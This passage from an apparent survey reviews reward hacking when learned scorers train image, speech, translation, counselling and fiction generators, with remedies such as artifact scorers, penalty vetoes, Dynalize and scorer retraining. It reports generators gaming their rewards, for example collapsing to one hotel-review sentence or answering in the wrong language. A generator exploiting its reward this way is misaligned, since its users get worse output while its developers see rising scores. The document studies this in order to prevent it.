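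Combining different measures in the reward may help. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained an enhancer with DNSMOS as its only reward, and 21 raters ranked it below the original model (Elo ratings of 1335 and 1476). An enhancer whose reward also included speech-recognition accuracy and a second predictor of human ratings ranked first, at 1571. Each rater saw only ten pairs, spread over ten possible match-ups, so the exact ratings are uncertain.

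Another option is to generate corrective labels automatically. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, first trained an enhancer against a frozen predictor of human ratings, which had been trained on other systems' speech. The predicted rating rose by 0.26 while PESQ fell by 0.23. They then searched for altered recordings that the predictor overrated but other automatic measures marked down, and retrained it to score the unaltered versions higher. With the retrained predictor as the reward, PESQ fell by only 0.03, though another measure of distortion worsened almost as much as before. Retraining on random alterations, without the search, worked about as well. They ran no listening test, and the retrained predictor's average correlation with human ratings on twelve other datasets fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

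## Image and video quality scorers used as rewards

Developers train image generators against scorers that predict human opinion, because a request for a picture of a bird has no single correct answer. For speech enhancement they can compute PESQ, because every enhanced recording has a clean original to compare it with. Developers usually freeze the image scorer, though newer methods such as CoRe and Adv-GRPO update it during training.

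### How the common scorers were built

Most studies use one of five scorers. CLIP and BLIP, which four of them build on, are models that relate pictures to captions.

| Scorer | Built on | Pictures it learned from | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor (2022) | CLIP | Photographs, logos and early generators' pictures | Online raters, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | Stable Diffusion pictures for real users' prompts | Expert annotators |
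| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | Pictures from several diffusion models | Users of a web app, judging pictures for their own prompts |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | Pictures from nine generators, and photographs | Paid annotators |
| HPSv3 (2025) | A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model | Pictures from older and newer generators, and photographs | Paid annotators |

The LAION predictor scores a picture without using the prompt, so it cannot measure whether the picture shows what the user asked for. The other four take the prompt as an input and were trained on choices between pictures for the same prompt. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageReward was trained on 137,000 such pairs.

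Developers mostly use these scorers on generators newer than the ones whose images the scorers were trained on. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the scorers on MMRB2, a benchmark outside their training data. ImageReward picked the preferred image in 53.0% of pairs, HPSv2 in 54.6%, PickScore in 57.4% and HPSv3 in 59.4%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 reached 74.0% on test pairs from its own dataset. MMRB2's prompts also differ from that dataset's, so newer generators may not explain the whole drop.

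Kao's team then used HPSv3 to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On short prompts, its overall score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF, an instruction-following benchmark, but fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++, which tests similar abilities. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The trained generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

Developers can score a video by applying an image scorer to each frame and averaging the results. Shuffling the frames doesn't change this average, so it doesn't measure motion, and a generator can raise it by repeating one attractive frame. Dedicated video scorers therefore learn from people's ratings of whole clips, often with separate scores for picture quality, motion and agreement with the prompt.

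### One generator, four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different rewards affect the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that builds a picture token by token, in four separate runs. One run used HPSv2, which had learned from people's choices between other generators' pictures. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check for the objects named in the prompt. A third used an alignment scorer, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last combined HPSv2 with the detector.

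Training on each reward raised its own measure and closely related ones but lowered others. Training on HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered measures of whether the right objects were present, while training on the detector or the alignment scorer did the reverse. Training on the combination gave steadier, more moderate gains. The HPSv2 run began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of roughly 3,000 planned.

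HPSv2 led to pictures with garish, oversaturated colours, and the detector and alignment scorer led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. All four runs also produced malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To see whether the scorers could detect such flaws, Hong's team assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, and human judgement marked one as clean and the other as flawed. A tie counts as half a correct answer:

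| Scorer | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (picture quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (picture quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Alignment scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
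| UnifiedReward (quality and alignment) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Added artifact scorer | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing scores between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so HPSv2's result is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic score tended to favour the flawed pictures. The detector and the alignment scorer tied on more than 70% of pairs, but when they scored the two pictures differently, they were correct about three-quarters of the time. A tie gives training no signal, so these two scorers mostly fail to discourage flaws.

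The artifact scorer in the last row is the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights unchanged. Hong's team asked it whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and used about 200 labelled, model-generated pictures to improve the question. In each round, an automatic procedure rewrote the question based on the model's mistakes and kept the best versions. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The paper does not rule out an overlap between the 202 test pairs and the pictures used for tuning, which would make the 80% figure too high.

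The researchers then added this score to each training reward. GPT-4o judged the results on the WISE benchmark, with weights of 70% for agreement with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with artifact scorer | 7B model | 7B with artifact scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
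| Alignment scorer | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

The artifact scorer helped in every run, mainly by improving realism. Adding it to the smaller model's HPSv2 run raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. Every reward improved the smaller model even without the artifact scorer, so a generator can exploit a reward and still end up better overall. HPSv2 alone made the larger model worse. Hong's team evaluated the trained generators only with automatic judges, which may miss some of the same distortions as the rewards.

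Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found a similar conflict when they trained a generator only on CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its caption. After 400 steps, that measure had risen by 7.3%, but the ratings from two preference scorers had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Their method combines several scorers and sets a separate target for each prompt. If GPT-4o detects early signs of collapse, the method removes the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. They report that human evaluators preferred the results nearly 80% of the time.

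### Does following the gradient do more harm?

Hong's team used reinforcement learning, but training on the scorer's gradient should find the scorer's errors faster, because a picture can change in so many directions. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Among small changes of the same total size, a change along the gradient raises the score the most. A random change of that size typically moves the score by 1/887 as much (887 is the square root of 786,432), and the best of 24 random changes raises it by only about 0.2% as much. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture can therefore raise the score a great deal, yet random sampling would hardly ever find it.

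Real training narrows the gap because it changes the generator's weights, not individual pixels. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) also point out in *ReDiF* that, for the same random denoising process, both methods estimate the same gradient on average. Sampling gives a noisier estimate, and its randomness smooths over very narrow peaks in the score. Using the gradient also speeds up genuine improvements, so a fair comparison has to look at the quality each method produces at the same score.

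In the closest test, Zhang and Tzeng's team at Pinterest and MIT trained Stable Diffusion 2 with five methods on 1.5 million prompts, using ImageReward as the reward. ImageReward was trained on experts' choices between pictures from other versions of Stable Diffusion. As an independent measure, human raters compared pictures for 400 prompts. Stable Diffusion 2's ImageReward score before this training was 0.170.

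| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward score | Training hours | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 6.9 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 12.1 | 1 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 8.4 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 33.8 | 2 |
| RAFT (fine-tuning on top-scoring pictures) | No | 0.338 | 5.5, then diverged | 5 |

ReFL raised the score about three times as fast per hour as reinforcement learning, but its pictures had too much detail and noise. Reward-weighted training used only pictures from the starting generator, and people ranked it second despite its low score. The speed advantage of DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, depends heavily on the setup. Its earlier 200-fold advantage did not recur here. DRaFT still finished in fewer hours than reinforcement learning, but it needed about 4,000 steps to converge, compared with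 about 1,000 for reinforcement learning.

DRaFT and reinforcement learning reached nearly the same ImageReward score, but people preferred the outputs from reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on the scorer's gradient, as DRaFT does, harms quality more at a given score. However, the reinforcement-learning run also included the generator's original training loss to prevent overoptimization, which could explain the difference.

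*ReDiF* also compares reinforcement learning with direct gradients, using the same reward, starting weights and budget for both. The reward was similarity to a larger-budget generator's picture, as measured by frozen image encoders, so it involved no human preferences. With a reward that combined four encoders, reinforcement learning reached a Fréchet inception distance (an independent measure, where lower is better) of 18.6 on ImageNet and 26.4 on COCO, compared with 19.8 and 29.6 for direct gradients. The gradient runs lacked random denoising noise and passed the gradient through only some of the steps, and any of these differences could have affected the results. Reinforcement learning also began to exploit the reward when it ran for longer.

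*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) provides better evidence for the mechanism. Training with gradients from HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, raised the HPSv2.1 score while other measures and visible quality fell. Taking gradients from a flattened version of the scorer, whose score changes less abruptly between similar pictures, improved all the measures. So at least some of the harm came from sharp peaks in the score.

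*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made the reward grow more slowly, but that runs with and without the penalty exploited the reward in similar ways once they reached comparable scores.

### Accurate measures as poor training targets

Researchers in image restoration had already found that a measure can predict human ratings well and still be a bad target. Like PESQ, their measures compare an output with an original. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) first tested 17 such measures on a problem with a known answer. They started from random noise or a compressed copy of a picture and adjusted the pixels to improve the measured similarity to the original. Scores improved greatly on every measure, but many of the final pictures looked worse than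 the compressed copies.

The failures often occurred because the measure discards information and so gives very different pictures the same score. GMSD, for instance, takes the standard deviation of local errors across a picture. If every region has the same large error, the standard deviation is zero, which counts as perfect quality.

The researchers then used 11 of the measures to train networks to remove noise, remove blur, increase resolution and compress pictures. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a measure scored best on that measure, so the optimization had worked. Twenty-five people compared the outputs. For noise removal, they favoured networks trained on MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, or on the plain average difference between pixels. For the other tasks, they favoured networks trained on DISTS and LPIPS, which compare features from a neural network. Networks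 trained on other measures produced ringing around edges, white dots or exaggerated contrast.

MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than the average pixel difference does, but it was not a significantly better training target in any of the tasks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, built six quality measures with the same formula but different neural networks, and used each to train a network that increases image resolution. One measure had random weights and was the worst at predicting human ratings. As the only training target, it came second, with an average quality of 58.0, while the others ranged from 42.0 to 59.4. It came last when the researchers added a network that learned to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. These results come from four automatic quality models, not human judges, so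 the exact ranking is less certain than Ding's.

### Votes, checklists and vetoes in 2026

When a picture gets a single preference score, attractive lighting can make up for a missing object. Rubric rewards instead score the picture on explicit criteria. Kao's team learned a set of general criteria from just 256 pairs of pictures labeled with human preferences. A vision-language model proposed criteria that might explain people's choices, scored both pictures in each pair on every criterion, and proposed more criteria after seeing pairs that the current set ranked wrongly. The team used logistic regression to remove redundant criteria and weight the rest.

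With an 8-billion-parameter judge, this rubric-based reward agreed with 62.5% of MMRB2's preferences. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with it improved scores on both TIIF and UniGenBench++, while training with HPSv3 did not improve both. Thirty people then chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

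Ban, Hsu and colleagues from Arena and UCLA combined both approaches in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026). Arena runs a website where people compare two models' outputs without knowing which models produced them. The team trained a 27-billion-parameter scorer on about 5 million of these votes, on pictures from more than 100 generators, and froze it. They then trained FLUX.2 [dev], an open generator with 32 billion parameters, using several versions of the reward. They repeated the experiments with PickScore in place of the Arena scorer.

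The full reward adds two checklists to the preference score. A faithfulness checklist, with about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, checks whether the picture contains what the prompt requested. A constraint checklist is for checking whether the generator added unwanted things, and applies only to prompts that call for strict adherence. A vision-language model answers the questions. The researchers put the three scores on a common scale and add them with equal weight.

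They designed the penalty for reward hacking after examining 205 failures of a generator trained on this reward. It often added garbled text, or made pictures photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style. If a detector finds such a fault, the preference score z becomes

z − max(z, 0)

A flawed picture with a preference score of 1.5 therefore gets 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps that score. A picture without these faults gets no bonus, so the generator cannot raise its reward merely by avoiding the faults the detectors check for.

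Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained generators' pictures with those of the original FLUX.2 on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the trained generators' win rates:

| Training reward | With Arena scorer | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Constraints added for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraints added for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
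| Veto added as well | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Fault detectors as an ordinary reward, not a veto | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the weights trained with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The preference score alone brought little or no gain, even though it was based on 5 million votes. The score kept rising while the pictures increasingly omitted requested content. Training on faithfulness alone was even worse, with a win rate of 36.6%. Using the veto worked much better than rewarding clean pictures directly, but no better than the same reward without the veto. The veto helped only when the researchers averaged the two trained generators' weights, and part of that gain may come from combining different runs.

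Training the scorer on more votes also helped. With the checklists in place, about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes gave win rates of 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1%, and the full dataset gave 64.2%. But a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the final generator trained with PickScore a higher win rate (62.3%) than the one trained with the Arena scorer (57.2%), so the advantage of the larger dataset depends on the judge. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts they used to measure win rates, which somewhat inflates all the win rates.

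In the final test, people voted blind on Arena. FLUX.2 [dev] rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with its original version. Ideogram 4, a stronger open generator trained without the veto, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to winning about 53%. These votes can expose the scorer's fitting errors, but they are a weaker check on its labelling errors because the scorer learned from earlier votes on the same website.

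## Text quality scorers used as rewards

Researchers who train translation models rarely have to build a scorer, because other researchers have already fitted scorers to human ratings from the yearly WMT machine translation competitions. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers can reuse such scorers as reward models. BLEURT and COMET compare a translation with a reference, usually written by a person, while COMET-QE compares it only with the source sentence. All three learned from ratings of other systems' translations, not from the outputs of the generators in the studies below.

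### BLEURT as a reward

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, fine-tuned four models that translate into English, using a frozen copy of BLEURT as the reward. For each source sentence, the model generated ten translations, BLEURT scored them, and training raised the probability of the highest-scoring translation relative to the lowest-scoring one.

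The BLEURT score rose for all four models. BLEU, an older formula that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with the reference, fell for three of them, with the largest drop for Japanese, from 28.8 to 20.8. A good translation can use different words from the reference, so a lower BLEU score does not prove that a translation got worse. The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to compare the trained and original models in three of the languages. The trained models won 23% of comparisons on coverage (how much of the content survives) and lost 17%, with the rest tied. They won 24% and lost 22% on accuracy of meaning, and there was no difference in fluency.

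Shu and colleagues conclude that the training produced real improvements. The crowdworkers' verdicts support this only weakly, because there were only about 150 comparisons and the lead in coverage was roughly nine comparisons. The researchers also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, ten about the same and five worse.

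Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues reported a much worse outcome in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023). They trained translation models in six language directions, using several scorers as rewards. When they used BLEURT as the reward for translating English into German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences into the same slightly garbled German text, which praised a hotel's location and helpful staff, and another 386 into a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine.

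Yan and colleagues trace the exploit to the data. The English-German training set contains many hotel reviews, so the generator could already produce such sentences easily. They suspect that BLEURT overrated these sentences because its training data came partly from the same collections. Another scorer, BARTScore, was not trained on human ratings and rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns it. Using it as the reward led a German-to-English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

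Neither COMET nor UniTE, a similar scorer, caused a collapse of this kind. BLEURT also worked well as a reward for translating into English, where COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT scores. That may be why Shu's models did not collapse, although the two studies also used different versions of BLEURT and different training methods.

Yan's remedy was to keep part of the ordinary training loss, which trains the model to match the reference word by word, or to combine several scorers. Scores from scorers built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together, so combining those scorers should help less.

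### A check for length and language

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used scorers that need no reference translation, which lets developers train on any text in the source language. They trained by rejection sampling. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, they sampled eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences and fine-tuned the generator on the highest-scoring translation of each sentence. They measured quality mainly with BLEURT, which was not used in training. With COMET-QE as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT scores fell in three of four settings.

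COMET-QE could score bad translations above correct ones. For a Chinese sentence about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky, it gave a correct English translation 2.84, a version that went on to invent five rules for drinking responsibly 5.60, and a translation into German 4.58. Because the generator learned only from the highest-scoring translations, errors in those translations became more common in the next round. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language stayed rare for much of the training and then increased sharply.

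The researchers added a simple check. A program compared the length of each translation with the length of its source, identified its language, and excluded it from selection if either was wrong. The table shows the setting with the worst collapse, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on language pairs with little data, such as Czech and Ukrainian:

| Measure | Before this training | Scorer alone | Scorer with the check |
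|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
| COMET | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

COMET rose slightly even as the translations became much worse. He and colleagues suspect that COMET and the closely related COMET-QE both score text in the wrong language too highly. In another setting, training on the scorer alone raised BLEURT from 58.6 to 69.6, and adding the check made no difference.

Professional translators compared some of the translations into Chinese and English. They rated those from the model trained with the check as good as or better than the original model's in 92.5% of comparisons for Chinese and 87.3% for English. They did not rate translations from the setting in the table. The check cannot detect invented content in a translation that has the right length and language.

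### Too many top marks

Some newer scorers are language models that reason about a translation before giving it a mark. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such scorers give the top mark too often when they judge each translation separately. On seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top mark to between 28% and 64% of translations.

Frequent top marks are a problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of four translations if all of them get the top mark. If 64% of translations get the top mark, this would happen in 17% of groups even if the marks were independent. It would happen more often in practice, because translations of an easy sentence all tend to get top marks.

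Scoring translations separately also misses real differences in quality. The researchers paired expert translations of difficult sentences, full of idioms and slang, with translations by a weaker model. Gemini ranked the expert translation higher in 51% of pairs when it scored the two separately, and in 89% when it read them together.

They then tested what happens in training. A scorer with 7 billion parameters learned Gemini's separate marks for translations between Chinese and English. Most of these translations came from a model built on the same base as the generator, with some human references mixed in. During training, the reward quickly approached its ceiling. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the results, which the table compares with those of a scorer that reads the whole group and ranks it:

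| Direction | Before this training | Separate marks | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| English to Chinese | 76.8 | 45.5 | 87.9 |
| English to seven European languages | 65.7 | 8.2 | 83.9 |

These generators got much worse because they learned to answer in English whatever the target language, and the scorer did not penalize this. A missing signal would only have stalled the training. He's language check would have caught the error. Group ranking avoided it here, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it gives the best translation in a group a high score relative to the others even if all of them are bad.

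### Dynalize: penalties written during training

He et al. could write a check for the common errors because they were few and easy for a program to recognize. In open-ended tasks, developers may not know what a generator will exploit until it does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that looks for exploits during training and penalizes them as they appear.

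They tested it on counselling and fiction, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator. The counselling scorer had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, though the paper does not identify whose replies they judged. The fiction scorer was ready-made and had learned from people's preferences between stories, not from this generator's outputs.

Two benchmarks with automatic judges measured quality. In MindEval, the generator counsels a patient simulated by another model, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

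The researchers first trained against each frozen scorer with no further protection. The scores rose for all 200 steps, but quality peaked and then declined, with MindEval falling from a high of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

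Some habits spread to the generator's reasoning, which the scorer did not grade. The story prompts came from an online forum, and the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize adds the following steps:

1. At each training step, the generator writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the frozen scorer rates all 512.
2. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the latest answers. It sees their scores, whether each beat the average for its prompt, and the penalties already in force.
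3. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers and describes each in a sentence or two. The system discards a description unless answers to at least two prompts support it, or if an existing penalty already covers it. It adds at most one penalty at a time.
4. A smaller model checks every new answer against all current penalties. Each match takes 0.5 off the score.
5. The system retires a penalty once none of the answers it samples triggers it.

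Suppose one counselling reply scores 1.4 and a plainer one scores 0.8. If the first opens with "Okay" and asks three questions at once, two penalties reduce its reward to 0.4, so training favours the plainer reply instead. GLM 5.2 runs in the background without delaying training, but the smaller model's checks add computation at every step.

The 20 counselling penalties included telling clients what they had realized before they said so, and offering a menu of options in place of a question. Among the 15 for fiction were stakes that grow to a cosmic scale and sceptics who convert after one short speech. The table compares the runs with and without the penalties:

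| Run | Best quality | Final quality | Scorer's average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, scorer alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, scorer alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the final Dynalize generator beat the best version trained on the scorer alone, so stopping that training at its peak would not have matched it.

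Late in training, about half of the improvement on MindEval came from one of the five criteria, natural language without repeated or formulaic phrasing. On that criterion, Dynalize averaged 3.66, compared with 2.52 for the scorer alone. On clinical accuracy and competence, the averages were 3.73 and 3.54. This pattern is unsurprising because the penalties mostly target wordy and formulaic replies.

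GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so its scores could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both sets of ratings showed a similar or larger advantage for Dynalize. No people rated the results, so psychologists might still disagree with all three judges.

An opening such as "Okay" becomes tiresome when most replies use it, even though it is harmless in a single reply. The scorer might have failed to detect this repetition because it rated only one reply per conversation. To test this, the researchers had the generator hold longer exchanges with a simulated patient and gave the scorer the generator's earlier replies. Without penalties, the generator's MindEval score still rose and then fell while the scorer's rating kept climbing.

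### Retraining the counselling scorer

Dynalize also produces a list of exploits with many examples of each, which developers could use to repair the scorer itself. The researchers tried this for counselling by building about 15,000 new pairs from replies generated during training. The rejected reply in each pair triggered at least one penalty. The preferred reply answered the same prompt, triggered no penalties, and scored above the 75th percentile on the old scorer. They then trained a new scorer on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so training samples.

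The new scorer's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the generator was trained against it, the generator's MindEval score again rose and then fell, while the score from the new scorer kept rising. Adding Dynalize to the new scorer again gave better results than using the scorer alone.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, and conclude that a generator will probably find new faults in a corrected scorer. Some exploits were new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night.", which might be a side effect of training the scorer to reject long-winded replies. But at least six of the 15 new penalties closely match old ones, including those against asking several questions at once and restating the client's words at length. The retraining may therefore have failed to remove some of the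 old faults, and may also have left or created others.

The labels are a further reason for caution, because the penalties and the old scorer, not psychologists, determined which reply in each new pair counted as better. An exploit that no penalty described could therefore appear in the preferred replies, and the new scorer would learn to favour it. The test shows that one round of automatic correction was not enough in this case, but it does not show what repeated rounds of fresh human labels would achieve.

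### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can avoid learned scorers where a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for the mathematics, coding and logic problems used to train its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons: the researchers had seen generators exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

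A program rewarded R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, for correct answers and for using the required format. It compared final answers to maths problems with known solutions and ran code against a set of tests. Over 10,400 training steps with only these rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For other requests, DeepSeek did use learned scorers. It trained the helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs of replies. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising while the generator's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, get worse. Codeforces tests a different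 skill, so the graph doesn't show whether the replies became less helpful.

The short period of preference training may have been useful. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports results before and after the final stage. The model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by language models. Its mathematics results changed little. The final stage also included checkable rewards, so the learned scorers may not account for all of the improvement.

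A program that checks answers has no fitting error, because nobody fits it to examples, but it can still leave out something developers want. R1-Zero's rewards didn't measure readability, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

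The main objection to relying on checkable rewards is that they cover only some tasks. Guo and colleagues concede that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they consider large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an unsolved problem.

Baldo and colleagues argue that learned scorers remain valuable for counselling and fiction because a program cannot check whether a reply to a distressed person is good, and a written list of criteria rewards only what its writers thought to include. They also cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even when they used the same criteria. Such disagreement would also affect a learned scorer, because its training labels depend on similar expert judgements.

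## Retraining the scorer on the generator's latest outputs

For tasks that no program can check, developers can try to keep a learned scorer accurate by collecting verdicts on the generator's latest outputs and retraining the scorer with them. The practice dates back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which collected feedback on an agent's behaviour throughout its training instead of once at the start. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) explains why this is useful. In early experiments, agents trained against a frozen scorer learned to exploit it, and without new feedback nobody could correct the loopholes they found.

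Developers of chat assistants had similar trouble. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their scorer predicted which of two answers people would choose less accurately when it rated both highly. They attributed this to a lack of high-scoring answers in its training data, and regularly updated both the scorer and the assistant with new comparisons. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) warned that a scorer's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the newest model's samples.

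### One round and its choices

A round of refreshing has four steps:

1. The current generator writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or another label source, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers fit a scorer to these pairs, with or without the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. They train the generator against the new scorer, then return to step 1.

Short rounds keep the generator's outputs close to ones that people have labelled, but a fixed labelling budget then leaves fewer labels for each round. Adversarial methods update the scorer continuously, which is practical only when labels are free. Leike and colleagues suggest asking people for feedback when the scorer is most uncertain.

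Developers also have to decide which pairs to keep. Old pairs are already available, but whether they help depends on the scorer's capacity. In the 4x − x² example, suppose the generator has moved from x = 0 through 1 to 1.5. A straight line fitted to outputs near 1.5 has the correct slope of 1. A line fitted to equal batches from all three positions has a slope of 2.57, and a step of a quarter of that slope would move the generator past the peak at x = 2. A scorer that could fit the curve would be more accurate with the old batches included, because they enlarge the sample.

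Each round produces a new scorer and a new generator. Developers can use only the newest scorer or combine it with earlier ones, and they can continue training the latest generator or go back to an earlier one.

### Four rounds with a gold scorer

Wolf and colleagues compared these options in a gold-scorer experiment. The generator was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that followed written instructions. In each of four rounds, it generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled each pair. The scorers used for training had 70 million or 160 million parameters. The gold scorer also measured answer quality on 2,000 instructions held back from training. Most results are averages of eight runs.

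The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), which let the generator move far from where it started. In round one, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and became negative. By round four, it stayed positive even at high divergences, whichever pairs the researchers kept, as long as each round restarted from the original generator. The gap between the trained scorer and the gold scorer narrowed each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

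Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring outputs, so Wolf's team also compared whole distributions of scores. They rescaled both scorers' scores to the same mean and spread, then measured the remaining difference using maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the difference shrank as the generator's outputs became more like the scorer's training data, then grew as further training made them less like it. It grew fastest in round one.

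Further rounds of retraining may not converge. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires that a small change in the scorer cause only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can produce a very different generator when the scorer changes only slightly, which violates that condition.

### Fresh pairs or more pairs

Pooling the pairs from all rounds gave the best results, but by round four it also gave the scorer four times as many labels. Two other conditions held the number constant, which makes it possible to separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data:

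| Scorer's training data | Pairs | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Round one: the starting generator's answers | 1,000 | Negative past a divergence of about 200 |
| Round four: latest batch only | 1,000 | Positive throughout |
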